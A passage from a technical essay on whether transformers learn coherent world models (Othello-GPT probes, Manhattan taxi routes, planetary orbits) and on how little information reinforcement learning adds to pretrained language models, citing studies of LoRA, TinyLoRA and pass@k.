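Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify the colours of the discs. The players take turns, and the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead were as much as 99.6% accurate, up from about 75%. Interventions also became simpler. Adding one vector to the activations flipped a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors, and another vector erased a disc, with an average of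 0.02.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as answering the worry that the two-layer probe had computed the board itself. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports nearly the same accuracies at each layer and finds that linear probes work even on a one-layer version of the network. The episode also shows that negative results can mislead, because a probe can fail when the network represents the same facts in different terms.

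### A board built from local rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the position. A person would replay the game and update the board after each move. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer can't do this, because each update depends on the one before, so a full game would take 60 layers and Othello-GPT has only eight.

The network seems to apply many narrow rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from earlier work. One neuron in an early layer responds when a player has just taken A4 and B4 and C4 hold discs, and it pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". This is often correct, because the new disc may well have enclosed its neighbours, but the rule doesn't check D4. If D4 is empty, and B4 and C4 belong to the player about to move, the new disc encloses nothing in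 that line. The rule is then wrong about all three squares, and other parts of the network have to outweigh it.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree with at most four levels of questions to predict the neuron's activity from the contents of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained over 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. When they replaced the activity of such neurons with the trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, whereas removing the neurons sharply reduced its accuracy.

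Singh and colleagues also switched off only the neurons associated with one pattern that makes a given square legal. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the square legal. So the neurons do roughly what their rules describe. But in most positions the square kept more than 1% of its probability, and they conclude that the network has other mechanisms they have not found.

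This is a repetitive way to represent the game. A programmer would write the check for enclosed discs once and loop over squares, directions and distances. A network with a separate detector for every case would need 960, an average of 16 per playable square. But a transformer can't loop within a single prediction, so a long list of rules may be easier to learn.

The network also has shortcuts that don't use the whole board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, it sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where a probe could recover every square, and this became more common as the game went on. Late in the game, nearly every empty square may be legal, so a simpler rule could be enough. Editing the network's board representation in late positions still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network seems to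 use that representation alongside the shortcuts.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. This total increased over the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Cao and colleagues also trained linear probes that could tell legal moves from illegal ones and identify which rule a move broke. This suggests that the activations contain information about how the board may change as well as about its current state. The paper leaves it to future work to test by intervention whether this information affects the predictions.

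### Larger models, same game

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including some with seven billion parameters. With the full synthetic dataset, every model's error rate fell below 0.1%. To compare what the models had learned, Yuan and Søgaard mapped one model's representations to another's and measured how similar they were after the mapping. Similarity was generally high. On synthetic games, for example, it was 93.1% between GPT-2 and Bart.

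They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. It looks weaker to me than an intervention would be, because two models can resemble each other by having learned the same shortcuts. The models compared here had also trained on only 20,000 games. At that stage GPT-2 still predicted illegal moves 26.8% of the time and Bart 31.7%, so whatever they had in common was not an accurate model of the game.

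When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2% with the full synthetic dataset and between 21.9% and 37.2% with the full championship dataset. Given an error rate below 0.1% for one move, we would expect less than about 0.2% for two. The difference is puzzling because a legal first move leads to a position much like those in the training data, so part of it may come from how the test worked. If it is real, accuracy on single moves greatly overstates how well these models would support even a short search.

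Yuan and Søgaard also compared models pretrained on ordinary language with models trained from scratch. The pretrained models often performed worse. With the full championship dataset, GPT-2's error rate was 5.6% from scratch and 13.6% after pretraining, although T5's improved slightly, from 4.3% to 3.8%. Othello's rules may have appeared in the pretraining text, but nothing in the Othello training data connected those rules with the 60 unfamiliar tokens. In terms of the worked example, the extra learning needed to make that connection may have cancelled the benefit of pretraining.

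### Belief states and maps

The moves in an Othello game fully determine the board position. In most environments, the past leaves some uncertainty about the current state, so a good predictor has to track the probabilities of different possible states.

Suppose a machine has two hidden modes. In mode A it prints a 1 with probability 0.9, and in mode B with probability 0.5. After each symbol it stays in the same mode with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An observer starts with no idea which mode it is in, and then sees a 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine printed it in mode A is

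$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.643.$$

The machine may have switched modes, so the probability that it is now in mode A is $0.643 \times 0.9 + 0.357 \times 0.1 \approx 0.614$. This is the observer's belief state. With three modes, a belief state consists of three probabilities that add to one, and we can draw it as a point in a triangle. Different histories lead to different points, and for some machines the points together form a fractal.

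In 2024, Adam Shai and colleagues reported that transformers trained to predict the output of such machines reproduce this geometry in their activations. According to Cao and colleagues, a linear map recovers the belief state, and later work found that the attention layers build it by adding a small correction from each earlier token. As in Othello, the network seems to combine many contributions in parallel instead of updating one state step by step.

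Belief states matter for planning because they can contain more information than predicting the next token requires. Two histories may give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for the one after it, and a network that represents the full belief state distinguishes between them. But the machines in these experiments are small and run without outside input, so the results don't show whether a network would learn how an agent's actions change the state.

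In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for maps of space and time in large language models, using linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* cites their work as evidence that language models learn abstract features that reflect how their data came about. It is some of the best-known evidence from models trained on ordinary text. But a probe for locations would also succeed on a model that had only stored a coordinate for each place name. Those coordinates would be useful, but they wouldn't show which roads connect the places.

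### What makes a world model coherent?

The Othello interventions show that changing one square changes the next move, but not that the network treats a position the same way however the game reached it. A coherent world model must give the same predictions about every possible continuation for histories that lead to the same state, and different predictions about at least one continuation for histories that lead to different states.

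A collection of local rules may happen to be coherent if the rules cover every case and their errors cancel out. Othello-GPT trained on synthetic games may be close to this. But training on prediction corrects only the errors that show up in the data, so the rules can contradict each other in cases the data doesn't cover.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into a test. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all sequences that are valid from state $q$, and let $L^m(s)$ be the set of sequences that model $m$ can produce after history $s$, ignoring those with negligible probability. The model has recovered the world if

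$$L^m(s) = L^W(q)$$

for every state $q$ and every history $s$ that leads to it.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model meets this condition exactly when it is always right about which next tokens are valid. But a model can be nearly always right without having nearly recovered the world. Their counterexample is a simplified game of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A model that gives every column probability 1/7, whatever has happened so far, contains no information about the board. But if the board has 1,000 rows, a column is rarely full, so the model predicts a valid move in more than 99% of states.

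To expose such a model, we have to look further ahead. Suppose column 1 has room for two more discs on one board and three on another, and all the other columns have plenty of room. Both boards allow the same seven next moves, but only the second allows three more discs in column 1. The uniform model wrongly treats that sequence of moves as possible on both boards.

The first part of the test measures how often the model treats two histories as different when they lead to the same state. The second part uses pairs of histories that lead to different states and finds the shortest sequences that are valid from one state but not the other. It measures what share of these differences the model reproduces, and what share of the differences in the model's own predictions are real. The uniform Connect Four model reproduces none of the real differences.

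### New York taxi routes

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and turned the routes between them into lists of directions. The street network has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained some models on shortest routes, some on routes with random disturbances to imitate traffic, and some on random walks.

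The test showed that the models' implied world models were far from the real street network, although the models did extremely well by ordinary measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were valid, they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their activations appeared to encode the current location. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted a model's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that crossed above other streets. When detours forced the models off their usual routes, they could no longer plan routes reliably.

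These models appeared to represent the taxi's location without a coherent representation of how the streets connect, which is a reason to be cautious about maps found by probes.

The transformer probably had enough room to store a complete map. Recording each street's destination (about 12.2 bits) and compass direction (3 bits for eight possibilities), and marking where each intersection's list of streets ends, would take roughly 160,000 bits for the whole network. That is very little for a model with millions of weights. It more likely failed to learn the complete map because doing so would have improved its predictions only slightly. On ordinary routes, local rules about which turns tend to follow which work nearly as well.

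The same effect occurs in Othello models, but not in all of them. In their summary of this work, Cao and colleagues report that the championship version of Othello-GPT may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid. The version trained on synthetic games doesn't have these failures. Those games are played at random and reach many unusual positions, while experts keep to a much narrower range, where rules that only work for normal play are enough to predict moves.

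The synthetic version also trained on far more games, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of data. But Yuan and Søgaard's results suggest that the kind of data matters too. GPT-2 made fewer illegal predictions after training on the full set of roughly 130,000 championship games (5.6%) than after training on 200,000 synthetic ones (13.6%). Training on expert games makes it easier for a model to look competent on other expert games, so good performance on them is weak evidence that it has learned a coherent model of the game.

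### Planetary orbits

The pretraining argument also requires that fine-tuning reuse what the base model has learned. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues tested this more directly with what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the model on new tasks and examined how it generalized, whereas an ordinary probe examines the model's activations.

In the simplest version, the researchers choose a world model to test for, such as the Othello board. They give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a small set of labeled examples. They then collect its predictions for inputs it hasn't seen, and repeat this with many sets of random labels. Because the labels are random, a label can only carry over from one input to another if the model treats the two as alike.

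Write $\hat m_D(x)$ for the model's prediction on input $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ for the true state. The two scores are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\left[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \ne \phi(x')\right].$$

R-IB is high if two histories that lead to the same board get the same label. D-IB is high if histories that lead to different boards often get different labels. Both scores are needed because a model that always outputs 0 scores 1 on R-IB and 0 on D-IB. A learner given the true states would score 1 on R-IB and about one half on D-IB, because random labels for different states agree half the time.

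The models trained on Othello grouped positions by their legal next moves more than by the board itself, so they would tend to group together different boards that allow the same moves. This grouping is sensible if the only task is to predict the next move. It would be a problem for a planner, because boards that allow the same moves now may allow different ones later.

For orbits, the researchers simulated planets moving around a star and trained a transformer on their positions at regular intervals. It learned to predict the paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The state of such a system is continuous, so they compared the model with an ideal learner with access to the true positions, velocities and masses. Across many small fine-tuning datasets, they measured how well predictions at one point predicted those at another. The model's results were far from the ideal learner's,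 but would have matched them if the model had organized its knowledge around the Newtonian state.

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet at each point of its path, but its predictions were poor. Symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, recovered a nonsensical law of gravity from them, and the law changed depending on which part of the data the researchers used. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics instead of one compact theory.

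A network could predict orbits without representing forces, much as Kepler described planetary paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Looking for Newtonian forces might therefore miss a perfectly good geometric model, just as the first linear probes on Othello-GPT looked for colours when the network represented "mine" and "yours". But the size and period of an ellipse determine a planet's acceleration at every point, so a consistent geometric model should at least support a consistent law. A law that changes with the data is hard to reconcile with such a model.

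*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) looks for the explanation of the model's failure in the network's inductive biases. Even a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens did not learn gravitational forces. If inductive biases are the cause, more data of the same kind may not be enough.

Vafa and colleagues also found that models with better scores on the inductive bias probe did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the underlying state. This supports the idea that later training can benefit when a base model organizes its knowledge in the right way, but accurate prediction during pretraining doesn't guarantee that the model has done so.

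### From toy worlds to language models

The cleanest tests all use worlds with a known state. Researchers can probe a large language model for particular facts, but they can't list every state of the world that its internet training text describes and check whether the model treats equivalent histories alike. Applying these results to large language models therefore involves a good deal of extrapolation.

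There are reasons to expect large models to do better. Their data covers far more situations and includes explanations of physics as well as observations of moving objects. Zhu points out that, depending on the context, next-token prediction on such data can mean predicting what someone does, what happens as a result, or which action must have led to a known outcome. A model that has to get all of these right is less able to rely on rules that only work in one direction.

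On the other hand, people's descriptions of the world mostly concern actions that somebody thought worth taking or writing about, so text may resemble championship games more than random play. A language model could have a fairly coherent model of cooking dinner but a patchy one of what happens if someone restarts three particular servers in an unusual order. My best reading of the evidence is that coherence varies by domain, and that good predictions in a domain are little evidence that the model is coherent there.

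### Errors that search finds

Errors in a world model harm a search policy more than their frequency suggests. A search for the shortest route on one of the maps reconstructed from the taxi models would tend to choose flyovers that don't exist, because a false connection between distant streets looks like a shortcut. A policy that followed the usual turns might never encounter them.

The effect increases with the number of options. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts a wonderful result for one unfamiliar action in a hundred. A policy that picks an unfamiliar action at random will pick one of these 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, a search over 500 unfamiliar actions has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and it will probably choose one because the predicted result is so good.

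This changes the description-length calculation. If the base model in the worked example supplies local rules that cover only 90% of what search needs, 100,000 bits of the world model still need describing. The search policy then takes 110,050 bits instead of 10,050, and is shorter than a lookup table only above 11,005 situations instead of 1,005. If each lookup entry takes 2 bits instead of 10, the threshold rises to 55,025, more than half the threshold for 10-bit entries with no pretrained world model.

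The same gaps hurt the lookup policy much less, because it relies on the base model mostly to suggest good responses in familiar situations, where local rules work well. RL may also repair some gaps, because a policy that acts on a false prediction can receive a low reward. But the information for those repairs has to come from fine-tuning, so that part of the world model isn't free.

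## How much does reinforcement learning add to a pretrained model?

The most common training signal for reasoning models provides very little information for filling gaps in a world model. In RL with verifiable rewards, an automatic check marks each episode (one complete attempt at a task) as a pass or a fail, so the signal provides at most one bit per episode.

### How much information is in the rewards?

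A run of 100,000 episodes gives at most 100,000 bits of reward, or 12.5 kilobytes. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes, about 1.3 million times as much.

An episode carries a full bit only if a pass and a fail are equally likely. If the model passes with probability $p$, the average is

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits, which is 0.47 for $p = 0.9$ and 0.08 for $p = 0.01$. So 100,000 attempts at tasks that the model almost never solves yield only about one kilobyte.

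*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, applies this argument to real training runs. One of the lab's runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so its rewards carried at most about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model for 5.3 million episodes, so the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes.

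In supervised fine-tuning, every token of a worked solution can carry information. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that most of this information is useless for the task. The training objective treats all tokens alike, so the model has to absorb the irrelevant details too. RL gives the model far less information, but all of it is about which attempts succeed.

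The one-bit limit covers only the reward, and other things also shape the update. A basic RL algorithm changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the model's output and $R(y)$ is the reward. The reward determines whether to make the output more likely, but the gradient also depends on everything in the model's context. That includes the prompt and, if the model uses tools, any web pages, error messages and files that it reads along the way. Suppose each episode brings in 2,000 tokens of tool output with one bit of new information per token. Then 100,000 episodes bring in 25 megabytes, 2,000 times as much as the rewards.

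The general upper bound on fine-tuning has to include all of this, but probably much less of it ends up in the weights. Developers commonly leave tool outputs out of the training objective, so the model doesn't learn to reproduce them and learns from them only to the extent that they affect which of its own actions succeed. Graded rewards also raise the limit, since a score with 1,024 possible values can carry 10 bits.

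### Low-rank adapters

If RL supplies so little information, a small update should be enough to store it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the standard way to test this.

A layer in a neural network multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights $W$. If the input and output each contain 4,096 numbers, $W$ has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

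$$W' = W + \gamma BA,$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. At rank 1, $A$ is a single row of 4,096 numbers and $B$ is a single column. The adapter uses $A$ to take one weighted sum of the inputs, then adds that multiple of $B$ to the output. In other words, it can detect one pattern and respond by pushing the output in one direction. This takes 8,192 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter of rank $r$ has $r$ such pairs.

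Schulman and colleagues used RL to train Llama-3.1-8B on maths problems and found that rank-1 adapters did as well as full fine-tuning. They chose Llama over Qwen because Qwen's pretraining included data that improved its maths, which would have made it harder to tell what RL contributed. In a larger experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, training went almost identically at every adapter rank. With both adapters and full fine-tuning, the model's reasoning got longer and it began to backtrack and check its own work.

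In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, low-rank adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. This supports the explanation in terms of bits, because adapters of the same kind had enough capacity for what the model learned from RL. But a rank-1 adapter for this model still has about 3 million parameters, so the result doesn't show how much smaller the update could be.

### What full fine-tuning changes

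Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after RL that could change every weight. They found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, with 86% unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Supervised fine-tuning typically left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that RL changed were in nearly all of the matrices, and when the researchers repeated the training while updating only those weights, they got almost the same model.

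Reinforcement learning may leave most of a model's weights unchanged mainly because it trains on text the model was already likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on such text also left about 90% of the weights unchanged in one experiment, while preference training on unfamiliar text changed more than 90%. A KL penalty made almost no difference to how many weights changed.

RL appears to leave many weights unchanged partly because of rounding. The usual 16-bit format can't record a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size, and RL typically uses learning rates low enough for most changes to disappear. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains this and cites an earlier finding that the effect vanishes with 32-bit training. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted the unchanged weights with a test designed for the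 16-bit format and found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL, compared with typically 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. RL seems to move the weights less, but it may change many of the seemingly unchanged ones by amounts too small to store.

The number of changed weights is also a poor guide to description length. If RL changes 14% of 8 billion weights, identifying them could take 4.7 billion bits, not counting their new values. But the training run may contain thousands of times less information. RL changed about 14% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 671 billion parameters, or about 94 billion, which is nearly 18,000 for every bit of reward.

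Rank can mislead in the same way. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This is compatible with the success of rank-1 adapters, because many different updates can earn the same reward and ordinary RL doesn't favour the one with the lowest rank. Small random changes scattered across a matrix would be enough to give the update full rank. A better way to bound the description length is to look for the smallest update that works.

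### Updates of a few hundred numbers

An early attempt predates the use of RL for reasoning. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, studied supervised fine-tuning for classification. They trained only $d$ numbers, which a fixed random projection $P$ spread over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta_d).$$

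Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained model and $\theta_d$ is the list of $d$ trained numbers. A task's intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score from full fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, it was 207 on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing and 774 on a similar test with questions.

A method can meet the 90% threshold with less than 90% of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing. On a balanced yes-or-no task, for example, guessing scores 50%. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, the threshold is 76.5%, which is about three quarters of the way from 50% to 85%.

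Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret $d$ as a task's description length given the pretrained model. To test how pretraining affects it, they pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 updates. It fell throughout pretraining, although the model was not trained on the tasks during that time. This is some of the most direct evidence for the pretraining argument's central claim that pretraining reduces the information needed to learn a later task, even if the number of trained parameters is only a rough stand-in for bits.

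Morris and colleagues brought the approach to RL and reasoning. Their method, TinyLoRA, adds the product $U \Sigma M V^\top$ to a weight matrix, where

$$M = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u.$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the few directions in which the original weights act most strongly, so they come directly from the pretrained model. The $P_i$ are fixed random matrices that mix these directions. Training sets only the $u$ numbers $v_i$, which different layers can share.

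Reinforcement learning that trained only 13 parameters (26 bytes) brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to about 91% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The gain could be about 15 percentage points or less than four, because the paper reporting this result gives the model's score before this training as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table. Supervised fine-tuning with 13 parameters reached only 83%.

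The averages over six maths benchmarks are more informative:

| Model | Untrained | About 200 parameters | About 100,000 parameters | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 45.0% | 46.9% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 53.2% | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2% | 43.7% | 55.0% | 59.5% |

About 200 parameters recovered 80% and 87% of the gain for the two Instruct models, but only 29% for the maths model. The Instruct models had been fine-tuned before the experiment, so their figures apply to further training of a tuned model, which may need far fewer parameters than training a base model.

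Even so, thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 26 bytes, or 208 bits, far fewer than the 10,000 bits allowed for a search procedure in the worked example. If a model searches after an update this small, nearly all of its search procedure must have existed before RL, though RL could have switched it on or directed it at a new task.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the result beyond maths in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with an ordinary adapter. They then trained a second copy to imitate the first using TinyLoRA, and rounded each of its trained parameters to one of five values. Across maths, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the compressed copies kept 84% to 97% of the RL-trained model's accuracy.

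Their main purpose was to prove that the models would do well on new problems. If an update takes $C$ bits, and researchers test it with $n$ answers to each of $m$ training problems, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its true accuracy is no lower than its measured accuracy minus

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With their 456,285 maths problems, 64 answers per problem and $\delta = 0.05$, an update of 5,000 bits gives a penalty of about 7 percentage points. They report penalties of 7 to 8 points in three of the four domains, so their updates probably took a few thousand bits. At 10 bits per entry, 5,000 bits can store a lookup table of only 500 entries, so what these models gained from RL can't have been a list of answers.

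The compressed models did worse when Zhu and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and trained TinyLoRA directly with RL. So a good policy can have a short description that is hard to find with RL.

### Were the tasks nearly solved already?

These updates may be small only because the models had very little left to learn. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model and that only the style has to change, for instance to longer answers. Llama needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen to reach the same performance, and the researchers mention that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Small updates also helped only the larger models.

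Some of the apparent reasoning gains from RL may come from learning the answer format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) scored answers under a strict rule that required certain tags and a lenient one that didn't. In short runs, RL mostly taught the model to use the tags. After another 2,000 steps of training, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Formatting might also explain part of the gains on Zhu and colleagues' database task, which accepted answers only inside particular tags.

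The objection doesn't explain every result. Training just thirteen parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 3.3% to 16.0% on the 2024 problems from AIME, an American maths competition, compared with 20.0% for full fine-tuning. The test has only 30 problems, but a model that scores 3.3% is far from solving it.

If the base model already contains most of what a task requires, reinforcement learning should add little description length. The objection that the base model already had the needed knowledge is therefore close to a restatement of this argument, but it does limit how far we can extrapolate. Nearly all the results come from maths, programming and other tasks with easily checked answers, and they provide little evidence about tasks where the base model lacks important knowledge. A policy that acts in an unfamiliar environment may have much more to learn, including what its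 own actions do.

### Does fine-tuning reuse old mechanisms?

A small update suggests that the tuned model reuses the base model's mechanisms, and some studies have looked for those mechanisms directly. In 2024, Nikhil Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, in which a model is given text describing which object is in which box and must output the contents of one box. They compared Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned on other tasks, including arithmetic. The fine-tuned models performed better but used mostly the same circuit, which tracks the position of the correct object in the text. By transferring activations from a fine-tuned model into the original, the researchers traced most of the improvement to better handling of that positional information.

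In 2023, Samyak Jain and colleagues studied small models on artificial tasks, where they knew which abilities pretraining had produced. Fine-tuning could make an ability seem to disappear, but it usually just added a thin "wrapper" around an ability that was still intact. Pruning a small part of the network or training it for a few more steps could bring the ability back.

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning. RL usually changes the weights less, so reuse seems at least as likely with RL, though neither study shows this. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models more directly and concluded that base models already have mechanisms for steps such as backtracking, and that reasoning models mainly learn when to use them. As evidence, they activated those mechanisms in base models at suitable moments and recovered much of the reasoning models' advantage without changing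 the weights.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much of the gain from RL a small share of token choices can explain. RL had raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then generated answers by sampling from the base model wherever both models had the same most likely next token, and using the RL model's choice wherever they differed. This combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain, although the base model supplied about 96% of the tokens.

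The first borrowed token was always "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The later tokens were harder to replace. The RL model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model, but a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" after certain formulas cut the base model's score to 4.5%. Using the base model's most likely token at every disagreement after "Alright" gave a score of 14.7%.

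These results partly support Venhoff and colleagues. A few token choices can redirect a response thousands of tokens long, just as narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour in unrelated areas (emergent misalignment). But in a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording and very few were words such as "Wait", so "when to reflect" seems too simple a description of what RL taught this model. Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed rules for choosing tokens, so a learned rule might still be short.

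Studies of internal features give mixed evidence on whether RL creates new features or amplifies existing ones. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to break a network's activations into separate features, then track them through training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that RL amplified a stable group of reasoning features already present in the base model. It also found 13 features whose score for involvement in reasoning began near zero and rose during RL, and it describes the behaviours they represent as built from scratch. That description may be too strong, because a feature's score could also rise if the model started using an existing feature in a new context.

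*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially reduced accuracy. Injecting the same features into the base model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. The model evidently also needs to use these features in the right combination.

### New abilities or better odds?

If RL adds no new abilities, the base model should solve the same problems as the RL-tuned model when given enough attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

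Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts at each problem. They also examined the models' reasoning and concluded that current RL mostly raises the odds of solutions the base model could already produce. Zhang and colleagues observed the same pattern. With one attempt per problem, their RL model solved 19.8% of the problems and the base model 10.3%, but with 256 attempts the RL model solved 61.4% and the base model 61.6%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 GSM8K problems that one model got right only after RL, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

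A high pass@k can also come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would get 23% of them right at least once in 256 attempts. The base model does far better than that, but its answers are more varied than the RL model's, so it has more chances to guess correctly. Its pass@k at large $k$ therefore overstates how many of the problems it can work out.

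Mingjie Liu and colleagues (2025) used much longer RL training on a wider range of tasks than Yue and colleagues, and reached a different conclusion. They reported that their model solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran a more controlled test in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a transformer on simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew exactly what it had seen, and then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It learned to solve new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

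They then trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits. With 16 attempts, the RL-trained model found valid short solutions that the original rarely found with 1,024. The trained model could also apply what it had learned to new variables and to a type of simplification that training never required. In the symbol-rewriting experiments, the outcome depended on whether pretraining had organized the simple rules into procedures that RL could compress.

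These findings can be reconciled. Suppose a solution takes five steps, and the base model chooses correctly at each step with probability 0.1. It completes all five with probability 0.00001, so even 1,024 attempts have only about a 1% chance of producing a success. If RL raises the probability at each step to 0.9, the model succeeds 59% of the time, which in practice is a new ability. But the base model could already make the correct choice at each step, and if the same kind of choice recurs throughout, a very short rule might describe the whole change.

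RL can't usually learn such a chain all at once, because the model succeeds too rarely to earn any reward. Training can start with two-step problems, which this model solves once in a hundred attempts, and then move on to longer ones. This may be why studies that report new abilities so often use longer training and carefully chosen tasks.

Making good solutions more likely also requires some information about which ones are good. Zhang and colleagues tried making the base model's likely answers even more likely, without using any reward. On a maths test easier than AIME, this recovered only 18% of RL's gain for the same model, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. The reward therefore adds information that the base model's probabilities don't contain, even if it amounts to only a few bits.

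### Do the results hold for larger runs?

Most of these experiments use short training runs and models with at most 8 billion parameters, but developers have been scaling up RL quickly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best public check at a larger scale. RL left 86% of its weights unchanged, which is similar to the figures for much smaller runs, and Schulman and colleagues predicted that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its results. DeepSeek trained it by early 2025, though, and later runs may be much larger.

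Longer RL training seems to change more of a model's weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the share of weights altered by RL grew as training went on. Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same in one run, although the share seemed to level off at about 20%.

Frontier developers rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes pretraining as highly compute-intensive and post-training as moderately so. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates training compute, judged that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and expected totals to rise again once OpenAI learned to scale post-training productively. RL may no longer always use less compute than pretraining. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, reports that the coding company Cursor used more compute on RL for its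 Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

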